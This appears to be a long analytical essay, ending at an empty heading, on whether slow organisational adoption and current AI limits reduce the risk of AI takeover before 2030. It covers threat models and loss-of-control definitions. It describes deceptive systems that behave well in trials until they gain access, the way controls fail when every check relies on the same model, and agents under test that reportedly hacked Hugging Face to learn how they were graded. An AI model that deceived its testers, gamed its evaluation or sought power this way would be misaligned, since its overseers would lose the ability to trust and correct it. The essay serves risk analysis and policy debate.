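# Do slow organisations and present AI limits reduce the near-term risk of AI takeover?

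## What takeover risk is, and the argument for discounting it

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back, against the wishes of the people responsible for those systems. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to *AI industry debate*, a September 2026 overview in The Korea Times. The overview found no accepted estimate of how likely a takeover is or when it might come. Some people who think a takeover is possible in principle still give it little weight for the next few years, because organisations change slowly and present AI systems still fail at much of what a takeover would require. The discount is the share by which these two reasons lower an estimate of the risk.

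### What counts as a takeover

Loss of control is a wider term than takeover. It covers every case in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, whether the systems resist or people simply stop supervising them. Published definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in the survey of definitions in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), includes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That might include a company being unable to stop one runaway program for an afternoon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February, uses a much stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or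 impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates the extremely costly cases from the impossible ones and bases its scheme for responding to incidents on that distinction. Takeover belongs with the cases where regaining control is impossible. So a person can expect many loss-of-control incidents before 2030, some of them expensive, and still think a takeover in that period very unlikely.

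Takeover also differs from misuse, in which an AI system carries out a person's bad intention. Takeover scenarios usually start from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. The borderline case is a person deliberately telling a system to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists possible motives for doing so, including malice, a belief that less human control would be good, and emotional attachment to an AI system. This is misuse if that person can still stop the system, however much damage it does. If nobody can stop it and it holds power that its developer never wanted it to have, it is a takeover, even though a human started it.

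Accidents are harder to distinguish from takeover. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the comparison of a nuclear meltdown. Contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would be working against the people who wanted to contain it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) says that AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, while security practitioners mostly saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. Both can be right. The agents were after something nobody had asked them to get, which doesn't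 happen in an ordinary malfunction, but the incident was not a takeover because OpenAI could still shut them down.

Passive loss of control happens when people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Gradual disempowerment is the society-wide version, in which people lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI, without any sudden seizure of power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control in this way without any AI system gaining it. A borderline case would be a finance ministry that over ten years lets AI systems write its forecasts, then its budgets, then the audits of both. If the officials could rebuild the old departments but never get round to it, the loss is passive. If the systems slanted their advice so that nobody would propose cutting them back, it looks like a slow takeover. The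 distinction depends on whether the AI systems did anything to gain or keep power, and has little to do with speed.

### The two brakes

Organisational inertia is the tendency of organisations to keep their structures and routines when circumstances change. Its best-known application to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish adoption, one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the spread of its use through society. A company can release a new AI product to everyone in a day, but people then need time to change their workflows, learn where the product fails, and sometimes reorganise the firm around it.

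A capability limit is something a takeover would require that AI systems cannot yet do, or cannot do reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a loss-of-control scenario would need several abilities in sequence, over long periods, in real environments. If a plan has ten steps and any mistake ends it, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan only about 35% of the time. A system can therefore be good at every step and still be unlikely to succeed overall, though this calculation doesn't apply if it can retry or run thousands of copies.

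"Near term" means up to the end of 2030, a little over four years from October 2026, except where a forecaster uses another date.

### Takeover risk as a product

The chance of a takeover by some date *T* breaks into three factors:

$$P(\text{takeover by } T) = P(C) \times P(M \mid C) \times P(S \mid C, M)$$

*C* is the event that, by *T*, some AI system is capable enough to have a serious chance of taking over if it tried. *M* is the event that such a system is misaligned and tries. *S* is the event that it succeeds. The bars mean "given that", so the last term is the chance of success given that a capable, misaligned system exists and tries to take over.

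This breakdown fairly closely follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which names sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment as the ingredients of loss of control. Carlsmith had earlier estimated the risk by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. His first two (people can build such systems, and have strong incentives to) correspond roughly to *C*. The next two (aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, and some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways) correspond to *M*. The fifth, that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, is *S*. The sixth, that this would be an existential catastrophe, is a question of value that the shorter product leaves out.

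Capability limits act mainly on *C*. If no system can do what a takeover requires, the product is close to zero whatever the other terms are. Inertia acts mainly on *S*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the processes it touches are, what resources and channels it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot, for example, can reach far fewer resources than a system that can rent its own computers. Organisations that are slow to change are slow to give AI systems critical work, access or permissions.

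*C* and *S* are connected. How capable an AI must be to take over depends on how much access people have already granted, so heavy adoption lowers the bar for *C* as well as raising *S*. Narayanan and Kapoor think that inertia also affects *C*, because they expect the most advanced systems to need long feedback from real use before anyone can build them.

Slow organisations and present AI limits have little effect on *M*. The dispute over that factor is mostly about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so tend to seek it. The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this thesis do not establish what the case for existential risk needs. If so, the risk is lower, but for reasons unrelated to slow organisations or weak systems.

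Suppose, for illustration, that the factors are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2, which gives a risk of 1%. If capability limits halve the first factor and inertia halves the last, the risk falls to 0.25%, a discount of 75%. But the last factor is conditional on *C*, so halving it is justified only if organisations would still be slow in a world that already contains a system capable of taking over. That world may be rather different from 2026, so evidence that firms are slow to adopt today's AI is not enough on its own to justify the halving. If inertia would not reduce the risk in that world, the discount shrinks to 50%.

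### Who argues what

Managers and economists of technology supply most of the evidence for slow change. The standard example is electrification. The economic historian Paul David found that its productivity gains took decades to appear because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor based a general view of AI on this history. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that the changes will take decades, "not months or years", because there are so many bottlenecks between capability and impact.

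Forecasters generally expect faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the titles of their work suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would mean the normal-technology view was wrong. They still disagree about whether a laboratory can build such a system without slow feedback from the outside world.

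Researchers of long-term risk, including Carlsmith, ask what happens if AI can take over. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives one of the shortest timetables in this dispute. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he sees a risk that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

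### The argument in five premises

The case for a discount draws on several of these people, and none of them need accept all of it. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Organisations change slowly.
2. A takeover would need organisations to hand power to AI systems.
3. Present AI systems lack the abilities that a takeover would require.
4. Those limits will last to the end of 2030.
5. Slow change protects people more than it harms them.

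Therefore the chance of a takeover by the end of 2030 is substantially lower than rapid progress in AI would otherwise suggest.

The premises about capability could support the conclusion on their own. If AI systems lack the capabilities needed for a takeover now and continue to lack them until 2031, the speed of adoption hardly matters. The argument needs organisational inertia only if those capabilities arrive early, which is also when inertia would be hardest to sustain.

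The claim that organisations change slowly is the least controversial of the five. The claim that a takeover must wait for them is much more open to objection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. A robot that shoplifts because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible will not be given more important work. This argument is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it has the access it needs than for one that makes obvious mistakes early. They treat such deception as an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can catch. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues the essay, that slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs, but that an attacker "does not need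 to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They had human attackers in mind, but the same point applies to an AI system that gains access by hacking, since it does not need anyone's permission either.

The argument from present abilities has had official support for some time. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recorded broad agreement among experts that the systems then known posed no significant loss-of-control risk because their abilities were too limited. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant abilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement predates the summer's incidents and covers only the present, while the argument depends on what happens over the next four years. In the joint essay, both camps thought strong AGI would probably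 not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* forecasters thought this only barely more likely than not. Even taken at face value, that forecast does not rule out strong AGI in the last two years of the period.

The premise that slow change protects people is separate from the first premise, but it is easy to overlook because the two sound alike. The inertia that keeps a bank from giving an AI system control of its payments also keeps legislatures from writing rules and companies from fixing their security. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this when they call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. Whether inertia protects people on balance depends on whether the organisations that might hand over power are slower than those supposed to guard it.

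### Lower, later and less urgent

If all five premises hold, it follows only that takeover by the end of 2030 is less likely, but people tend to draw two further conclusions.

Delaying a takeover can lower the near-term risk without lowering the total risk. Say the chance of a takeover ever happening is 10%, with 3 points falling before the end of 2030 and 7 after it. Slow organisations and persistent capability limits might move 2 of those points past that date, leaving 1 before and 9 after. The near-term risk would fall by two thirds, but the total would still be 10%. Delay lowers the total only if people use the extra time to make takeover less likely. The AI Futures Project's forecasters want more time for this purpose. Their July 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

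The other claim is that takeover deserves less attention now. Whether it does depends on how long safeguards take to build as well as when the danger arrives. If a safeguard takes six years to build, work has to begin in 2026 for it to be ready in 2032. Waiting would be reasonable if most safeguards were quick to build, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation. The joint essay suggests that some policies don't depend much on the date. Its writers disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world, but they agreed that developers should submit to independent audits, that governments should build the expertise to follow the industry, and that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems.

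## How slowly organisations take up AI

Scholars were explaining why organisations change slowly long before anyone applied the idea to AI. An organisation can have good reasons to keep doing what it did last year, and most of the explanations don't assume that managers are lazy or foolish. Some of those reasons apply fully to AI, but others apply less well to a tool that any employee can open in a browser without asking the boss.

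### Where inertia comes from

Most work in an organisation follows routines. Levitt and March (1988) based their account of how organisations learn on this observation, and added that people tend to do what seems appropriate or legitimate in their position. For example, a clerk checks each invoice against the purchase order because that is how the office does it, not because she has worked out whether checking is worthwhile.

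The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman developed a theory of structural inertia, in which the things that make organisations reliable also make them rigid. As Kelly and Amburgey (1991) explain it, organisations need to be reliable and to account for what they did. A healthcare provider, for instance, may need to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. Organisations therefore formalise their goals and standardise their work, which keeps their structure much the same from year to year and makes it hard to change. Routines become more standardised as organisations age and grow, so big old firms should be the most inert. If they try to change something central anyway, they are more likely to fail. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) also derived that selection raises the typical level of inertia over time in a closed population of organisations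 (roughly, one that newcomers don't enter).

AI fits badly into such routines in that a language model may answer the same question differently on different days, and routines exist to prevent this inconsistency.

Another obstacle is that much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads. An insurance clerk may know that one garage always inflates its quotes, but an AI system can't learn this from the manuals because it isn't in them. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, infer that developers will have to learn from how AI is used in each sector separately, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy concerns slow this further, because a hospital or bank may refuse to share the records that would help.

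Sunk costs also favour the old way of working. A firm that has already paid for its software compares the full price of a replacement with only the running cost of what it has. This is sensible, and it can delay the switch to a better system for years.

Procurement is slow partly because somebody has to answer for mistakes. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing but didn't help doctors who had not yet spotted the infection. A hospital that knows this will want its own trial before it buys anything similar. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and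 insurance, and found that most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

Middle managers may have their own reasons to adopt AI slowly, since a manager whose standing depends on the size of her team gains little from showing that half of it is unnecessary. The evidence for this is rather indirect. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 47% of midlevel managers and ordinary staff reported some strain from using AI, such as mental fatigue or worry about their careers, against 31% of executives and senior managers. People under more strain might adopt AI more slowly, but the survey doesn't establish that they do.

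### Factories and the electric motor

Organisations have to change how they work before a new technology becomes profitable, and this is often the most expensive obstacle to adopting it. Paul David found this for electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he used the electric motor as a precedent to try to explain why productivity was growing so slowly during a wave of innovation in microelectronics.

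Edison's light bulb dates from 1879 and his first central generating station from 1882. By 1900 only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a retrospective on David's work. Citing David, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the gains did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after that first station, or until about 1920.

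Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts and drove the same machines in the same building, and productivity barely changed. The gains came with the unit drive, in which each machine had its own small motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument, explains that without heavy shafts overhead, architects could design lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. Workers gained more autonomy, so firms had to change how they hired and trained.

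The analogy only partly supports the expectation of slow change in AI. Electrifying a factory meant new motors, new wiring and often a new building, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that a chatbot needs. The delay from installing equipment should therefore shrink. Organisations still need to reorganise work, but AI might help with that, which electric motors could not. In *Lab vs. Life*, an otherwise sympathetic review of the normal-technology view, Steve Newman raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to restructure jobs around the machine.

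### Four stages and their speed limits

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI research changes society into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adjust. Experience from the later stages feeds back into the earlier ones, so a delay in any stage can slow the others.

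Methods advance fastest, but the two see a limit on how quickly AI can gain knowledge that nobody has yet. To go beyond what people already know about medicine or economic policy, an AI system would probably need experiments on people or institutions, and societies are unlikely to let developers run those at the speed of a computer.

Products take longer to develop because they have to be reliable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, learned to beat any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round put cars on real roads, where a mistake could kill someone. Even in booking travel or answering customers, mistakes do enough damage that a company can't simply let an AI agent learn by failing.

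Users then have to change their habits. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. This is evidence that users learn slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but they also report that use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a switcher that picked the model automatically. A developer can evidently remove some of the delay by choosing the model for the user.

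The last stage, organisational and legal change, is the hardest to predict because it often needs many parties to act together. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are obvious. A better AI model would not fix this on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They acknowledge in a footnote, however, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

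### How many firms use AI

The best count of American firms using AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each to respond once every 12 weeks for a year (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Around 10% responded between November 2025 and February 2026. That is still some 117,000 businesses, but the count will be inaccurate if firms that use AI are more or less likely to respond than others.

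Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. By that measure, adoption rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to 17.3%. Most of that last increase reflects the change of wording.

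On the new question, the share ranged between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the end of July it had reached 22%, up 4 percentage points since the start of the year, according to Tran's Minneapolis Fed article *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, about half of American firms would be using AI at the end of 2030. This is only a rough estimate, because adoption rarely rises at a steady rate for that long.

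Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were roughly right.

Adoption is highest among large firms. In the spring, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The rate was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. The higher rate among large firms is compatible with Hannan and Freeman's theory that the largest organisations are the slowest to change, because the theory is about changes to an organisation's core and most of this use is far from it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most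 often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks they already did, and just 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

Counting firms also gives a barbershop the same weight as a bank. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, sets the Census figure for the end of 2025 beside two other surveys:

| Who answered | What the survey measured | Result |
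|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Individuals (Real-Time Population Survey) | Share of workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | Share of the labour force at firms using AI | 78% |

Differences in firm size help reconcile these results. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56%. Most workers can therefore have an employer that uses AI even if most firms don't use it. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, and he treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work. Small businesses such as barbershops rarely control anything a takeover would need, so an average dominated by small firms is a poor guide to who might hand power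 to AI systems.

### What organisations get out of it

McKinsey's survey is a better source on large companies and on what they gain from AI. It drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations between 4 May and 8 June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

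Although 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to it, about the same as in 2025. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they reflect people's impressions of their own firms and were collected by a company that sells advice on reorganising around AI. The gap between the two answers is harder to dismiss, because the same people gave both.

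Tinkoff and colleagues attribute the gap to firms adding AI to old workflows, much as factory owners once attached motors to their old shafts. About 6% of respondents were "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This fits David's history well, but there were only 92 high performers, and a well-run company might both redesign its work and earn more without one causing the other.

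*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives a more exact measurement for software. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared their later activity. Adopters of all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps did not rise.

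The explanation Demirer and colleagues propose is that people still review, test and launch what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how severe that is. Let *A* be the supply of code, *H* the human work of review and release, and *Y* the finished output, all starting at 1:

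$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If *A* rises by 180% and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by about 24%. If *A* becomes infinite, *Y* rises by 26%. The 180% rise therefore produces almost all of the gain possible from increasing *A*, and only a change in the human stage can add much more.

The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Agents that work alongside a programmer allow a cleaner comparison and show the same pattern. They raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which may go through fewer steps before it is used.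 The ceiling applies only while people do the later work. If companies let AI review and release its own code, *H* is no longer the constraint, but the companies also lose much of the human checking that a cautious firm would want to keep.

### Accounts from people who manage the change

People who work directly with firms describe a similar gap between interest in AI and reorganisation around it. Marcia Hultman, who runs South Dakota's Department of Labor and Regulation, is helping the state's businesses use AI. She told Tran that very few of them had built it into their workflows, and that many "haven't even dipped their toes in the water". Most of the 40 applications for her department's training grants were for basic AI literacy. Ross Jahnke, who directs professional development programmes at the University of Minnesota, said that his clients want to equip their staff but often have no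 strategy for the whole organisation. Both hear mostly from organisations that want help, so their accounts probably make adoption look slower than it is.

Some firms have decided against using AI. Most non-adopters say that it doesn't apply to their operations, according to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026). Cost also limits use, and a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had constrained theirs. When the New York Fed asked businesses how they were retraining workers, it found that most were helping employees do their current jobs better, with little preparation for new roles.

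Pressure from senior leaders seems to help. McKinsey's high performers were twice as likely as others to say that their senior leaders showed real commitment to AI. A chief executive can raise chatbot use quickly by ordering everyone to use one, but deciding which approvals the company no longer needs takes longer, because somebody has to find out what each of them was for. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey says the limit is "the organization's ability to absorb change".

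### Faster individuals and hungrier competitors

Individuals have taken up AI much faster than their employers. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and chatbots now have hundreds of millions. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of American workers using generative AI for work rose by nearly 10 percentage points in the year to November 2025, growing fastest in the final quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* notes that generative AI is spreading as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s.

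In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute what such figures show. They attribute ChatGPT's early growth to curious people trying something free, which is weak evidence about the slower work that follows. Allen's figures partly support them, since only 12% of workers used generative AI every day. But daily use had grown by about a third in a year, roughly as fast as overall use, so not all the new users are just trying it out.

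Some workers use AI without going through their organisation, so its procurement process cannot slow them down. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function, and that such use sometimes occurs without formal adoption by the firm, a practice known as shadow AI. Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the gap between surveys of firms and surveys of workers, now that so many executives report adoption themselves, but he thinks it may remain a real problem for organisations.

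Competition could also reduce inertia. Newman suggests that nimble startups, lightly regulated countries or companies willing to ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might adopt AI early and then beat their more careful rivals. This seems to contradict Hannan and colleagues' theorem that selection makes organisations more inert. But the theorem covers a closed population, so the two are compatible if the early adopters are new entrants. For example, an old insurer might never reorganise around AI but lose its customers to a new company built around it. Allen cites research showing that younger firms are active AI users, and that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023.

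Narayanan and Kapoor answer that safety rules and liability will restrain even organisations eager to adopt AI, and that competition can cancel out AI's benefits. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, neither gains. AI has also caused less upheaval so far than people expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

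The data therefore support the claim that organisations are slow to reorganise around AI much better than the claim that they are slow to use it. Some regional surveys show very quick uptake. Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* reports that the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% to more than 60% in a year, though usually only a small share of each firm's workers used it. That is still mostly people using tools. Agents are different because a company has to give them permission to act, and their spread runs against the premise of slow reorganisation. The share of large companies scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points in McKinsey's last year of data. If that rate continued for another four years, nine in ten large companies would be scaling agents by the middle of 2030, though most of them would perhaps still be organised much as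 they are now.

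## Whether a takeover would have to wait for organisations to adopt AI

Slow adoption makes an early takeover less likely only if AI systems would have to get their power from the organisations that adopt them. If a system could get that power from a few organisations that adopt quickly, or take it without permission, the fact that most American firms don't use AI yet would offer little protection.

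### Trust that a system has to earn

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reasons for thinking that a takeover would have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute splits the path to loss of control into two steps. AI systems first gain power as they become more capable, and people then lose control of the powerful systems. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they work on alignment, which means making powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step. They think even a very capable model on a company's servers has no dangerous power until somebody connects it to something like a bank account or a power station.

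They therefore think the risk arises mainly when organisations deploy AI, and organisations deploy it in stages. An electricity company, for example, might let a system draft maintenance reports, then schedule repairs, then advise the engineers who run the grid, and only then run part of the grid. A system that drafts the reports badly would never be given control of the grid. If each of the three trial stages takes 18 months, a system that starts on the reports in October 2026 won't control any of the grid until April 2031.

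Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo deployed cautiously and had the best safety results of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. An AI system that quietly gained influence inside a company would probably be more like social media, since there would be no obvious accident to investigate.

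*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* treats its economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The economic argument is that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument, which doesn't rest mainly on slow adoption, is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. Someone who concludes from adoption surveys that takeover is unlikely is using evidence for the economic argument to support a conclusion about safety.

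The argument from graduated trust is about how organisations adopt technology, but it depends on how well they test AI systems. Their speed matters only if slower organisations test better. A company that quickly gave AI systems more responsibility after excellent tests would be safer than one that took ten years but tested them poorly.

### Systems that pass the tests on purpose

A deceptive system could behave well in minor tasks in order to be given more important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, known as deceptive alignment, and acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception.

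Ordinary trials do little to catch deceptive AI systems, as a made-up example shows. Suppose organisations try out 100 AI systems on minor tasks. Seventy are well behaved, 20 are misaligned and clumsy, and 10 are deceptive, meaning they are misaligned but behave well until they have more access. The trials expose 19 of the clumsy ones. Of the 81 systems that pass, 10 are deceptive, so the deceptive share has risen from 10% to about 12%. The group that passes is much safer overall, with 11 misaligned systems instead of 30, but 10 of those 11 are the kind that trials can't detect. Longer trials wouldn't help if the deceptive systems waited longer too.

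Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard deception as an engineering problem, reply that people looking for deception have several advantages. They can examine the inside of a system, which a manager can't do with a dishonest employee. They can also use AI in the search, so progress in AI helps them as well as the deceptive system. If such checks caught half of the deceptive systems in the example, 5 would remain among 76, or just under 7%. It is unclear whether real checks can do that well against systems much more capable than today's. Slow adoption doesn't settle that question, but it does give researchers more time to improve the checks before organisations entrust anything important to a deceptive system.

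Their other reply is that a system that fools its testers still has to get past the institution around it. Companies have financial controls, and industries have safety regulations. Engineers can add other safeguards, such as giving each system only the access its task requires or making its actions reversible. For example, a system that pays invoices may need a person's approval for any payment above $10,000. If three such checks each catch 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only one action in 1,000 gets through. But if the same tricks defeat all three, one in ten gets through. That could happen if the company's accountant, auditor and security team all relied on copies of the same AI model.

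Existing controls also protect people only if organisations apply them. Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, says that a review board tests each of the bureau's AI uses. But FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau had finished none of the required risk management for the nine high-impact uses that it disclosed as deployed in January. The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, then missed the April deadline. The unfinished risk management doesn't mean that the nine uses were dangerous.

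The FBI also designs its AI applications so that it can swap one model for another. This is sensible when the best model changes every few months, but it weakens graduated trust. The agency may have two years of experience with an application while the model inside it is a month old. To justify its trust, the agency would have to repeat the trials after each swap, which would remove most of the convenience of swapping.

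Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, accepts that controls are useful while AI systems are close to human level, but he doesn't expect them to work for long after that. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he compares the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still needs to know whether its staff are working for the enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI systems to become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Alexander concedes that if they are right, the controls might work indefinitely. The disagreement about deception is therefore mostly about future capability, and agreeing on how organisations behave today wouldn't resolve it.

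### The organisations that move first

Alexander's other objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Their evidence includes hospital software for predicting sepsis and tools for assessing criminals, which institutions buy after long meetings and expensive trials. Alexander thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. While hospitals still lacked a good sepsis predictor, doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients, often without involving the hospital. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He also gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions.

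Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that access to AI is not the same as diffusion, and that most work is mundane even in risky professions. A survey that counts doctors who use AI includes those who use it to transcribe their notes. By their figures, about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. A doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision and can be sued for it. This is a good answer about doctors, but doctors were never likely to hand power to an AI system.

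Alexander's more important claim is that only AI companies, governments and militaries matter much. If he is right, the average firm could ignore AI until 2040 without making an early takeover much less likely. It helps to test this claim separately for each way an AI system might gain power, because some depend on adoption much more than others. Organisations across the economy might hand it power, or a few governments or militaries might. A takeover might also begin inside an AI company, or come from a system on the internet that nobody had adopted.

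### Power handed over across the economy

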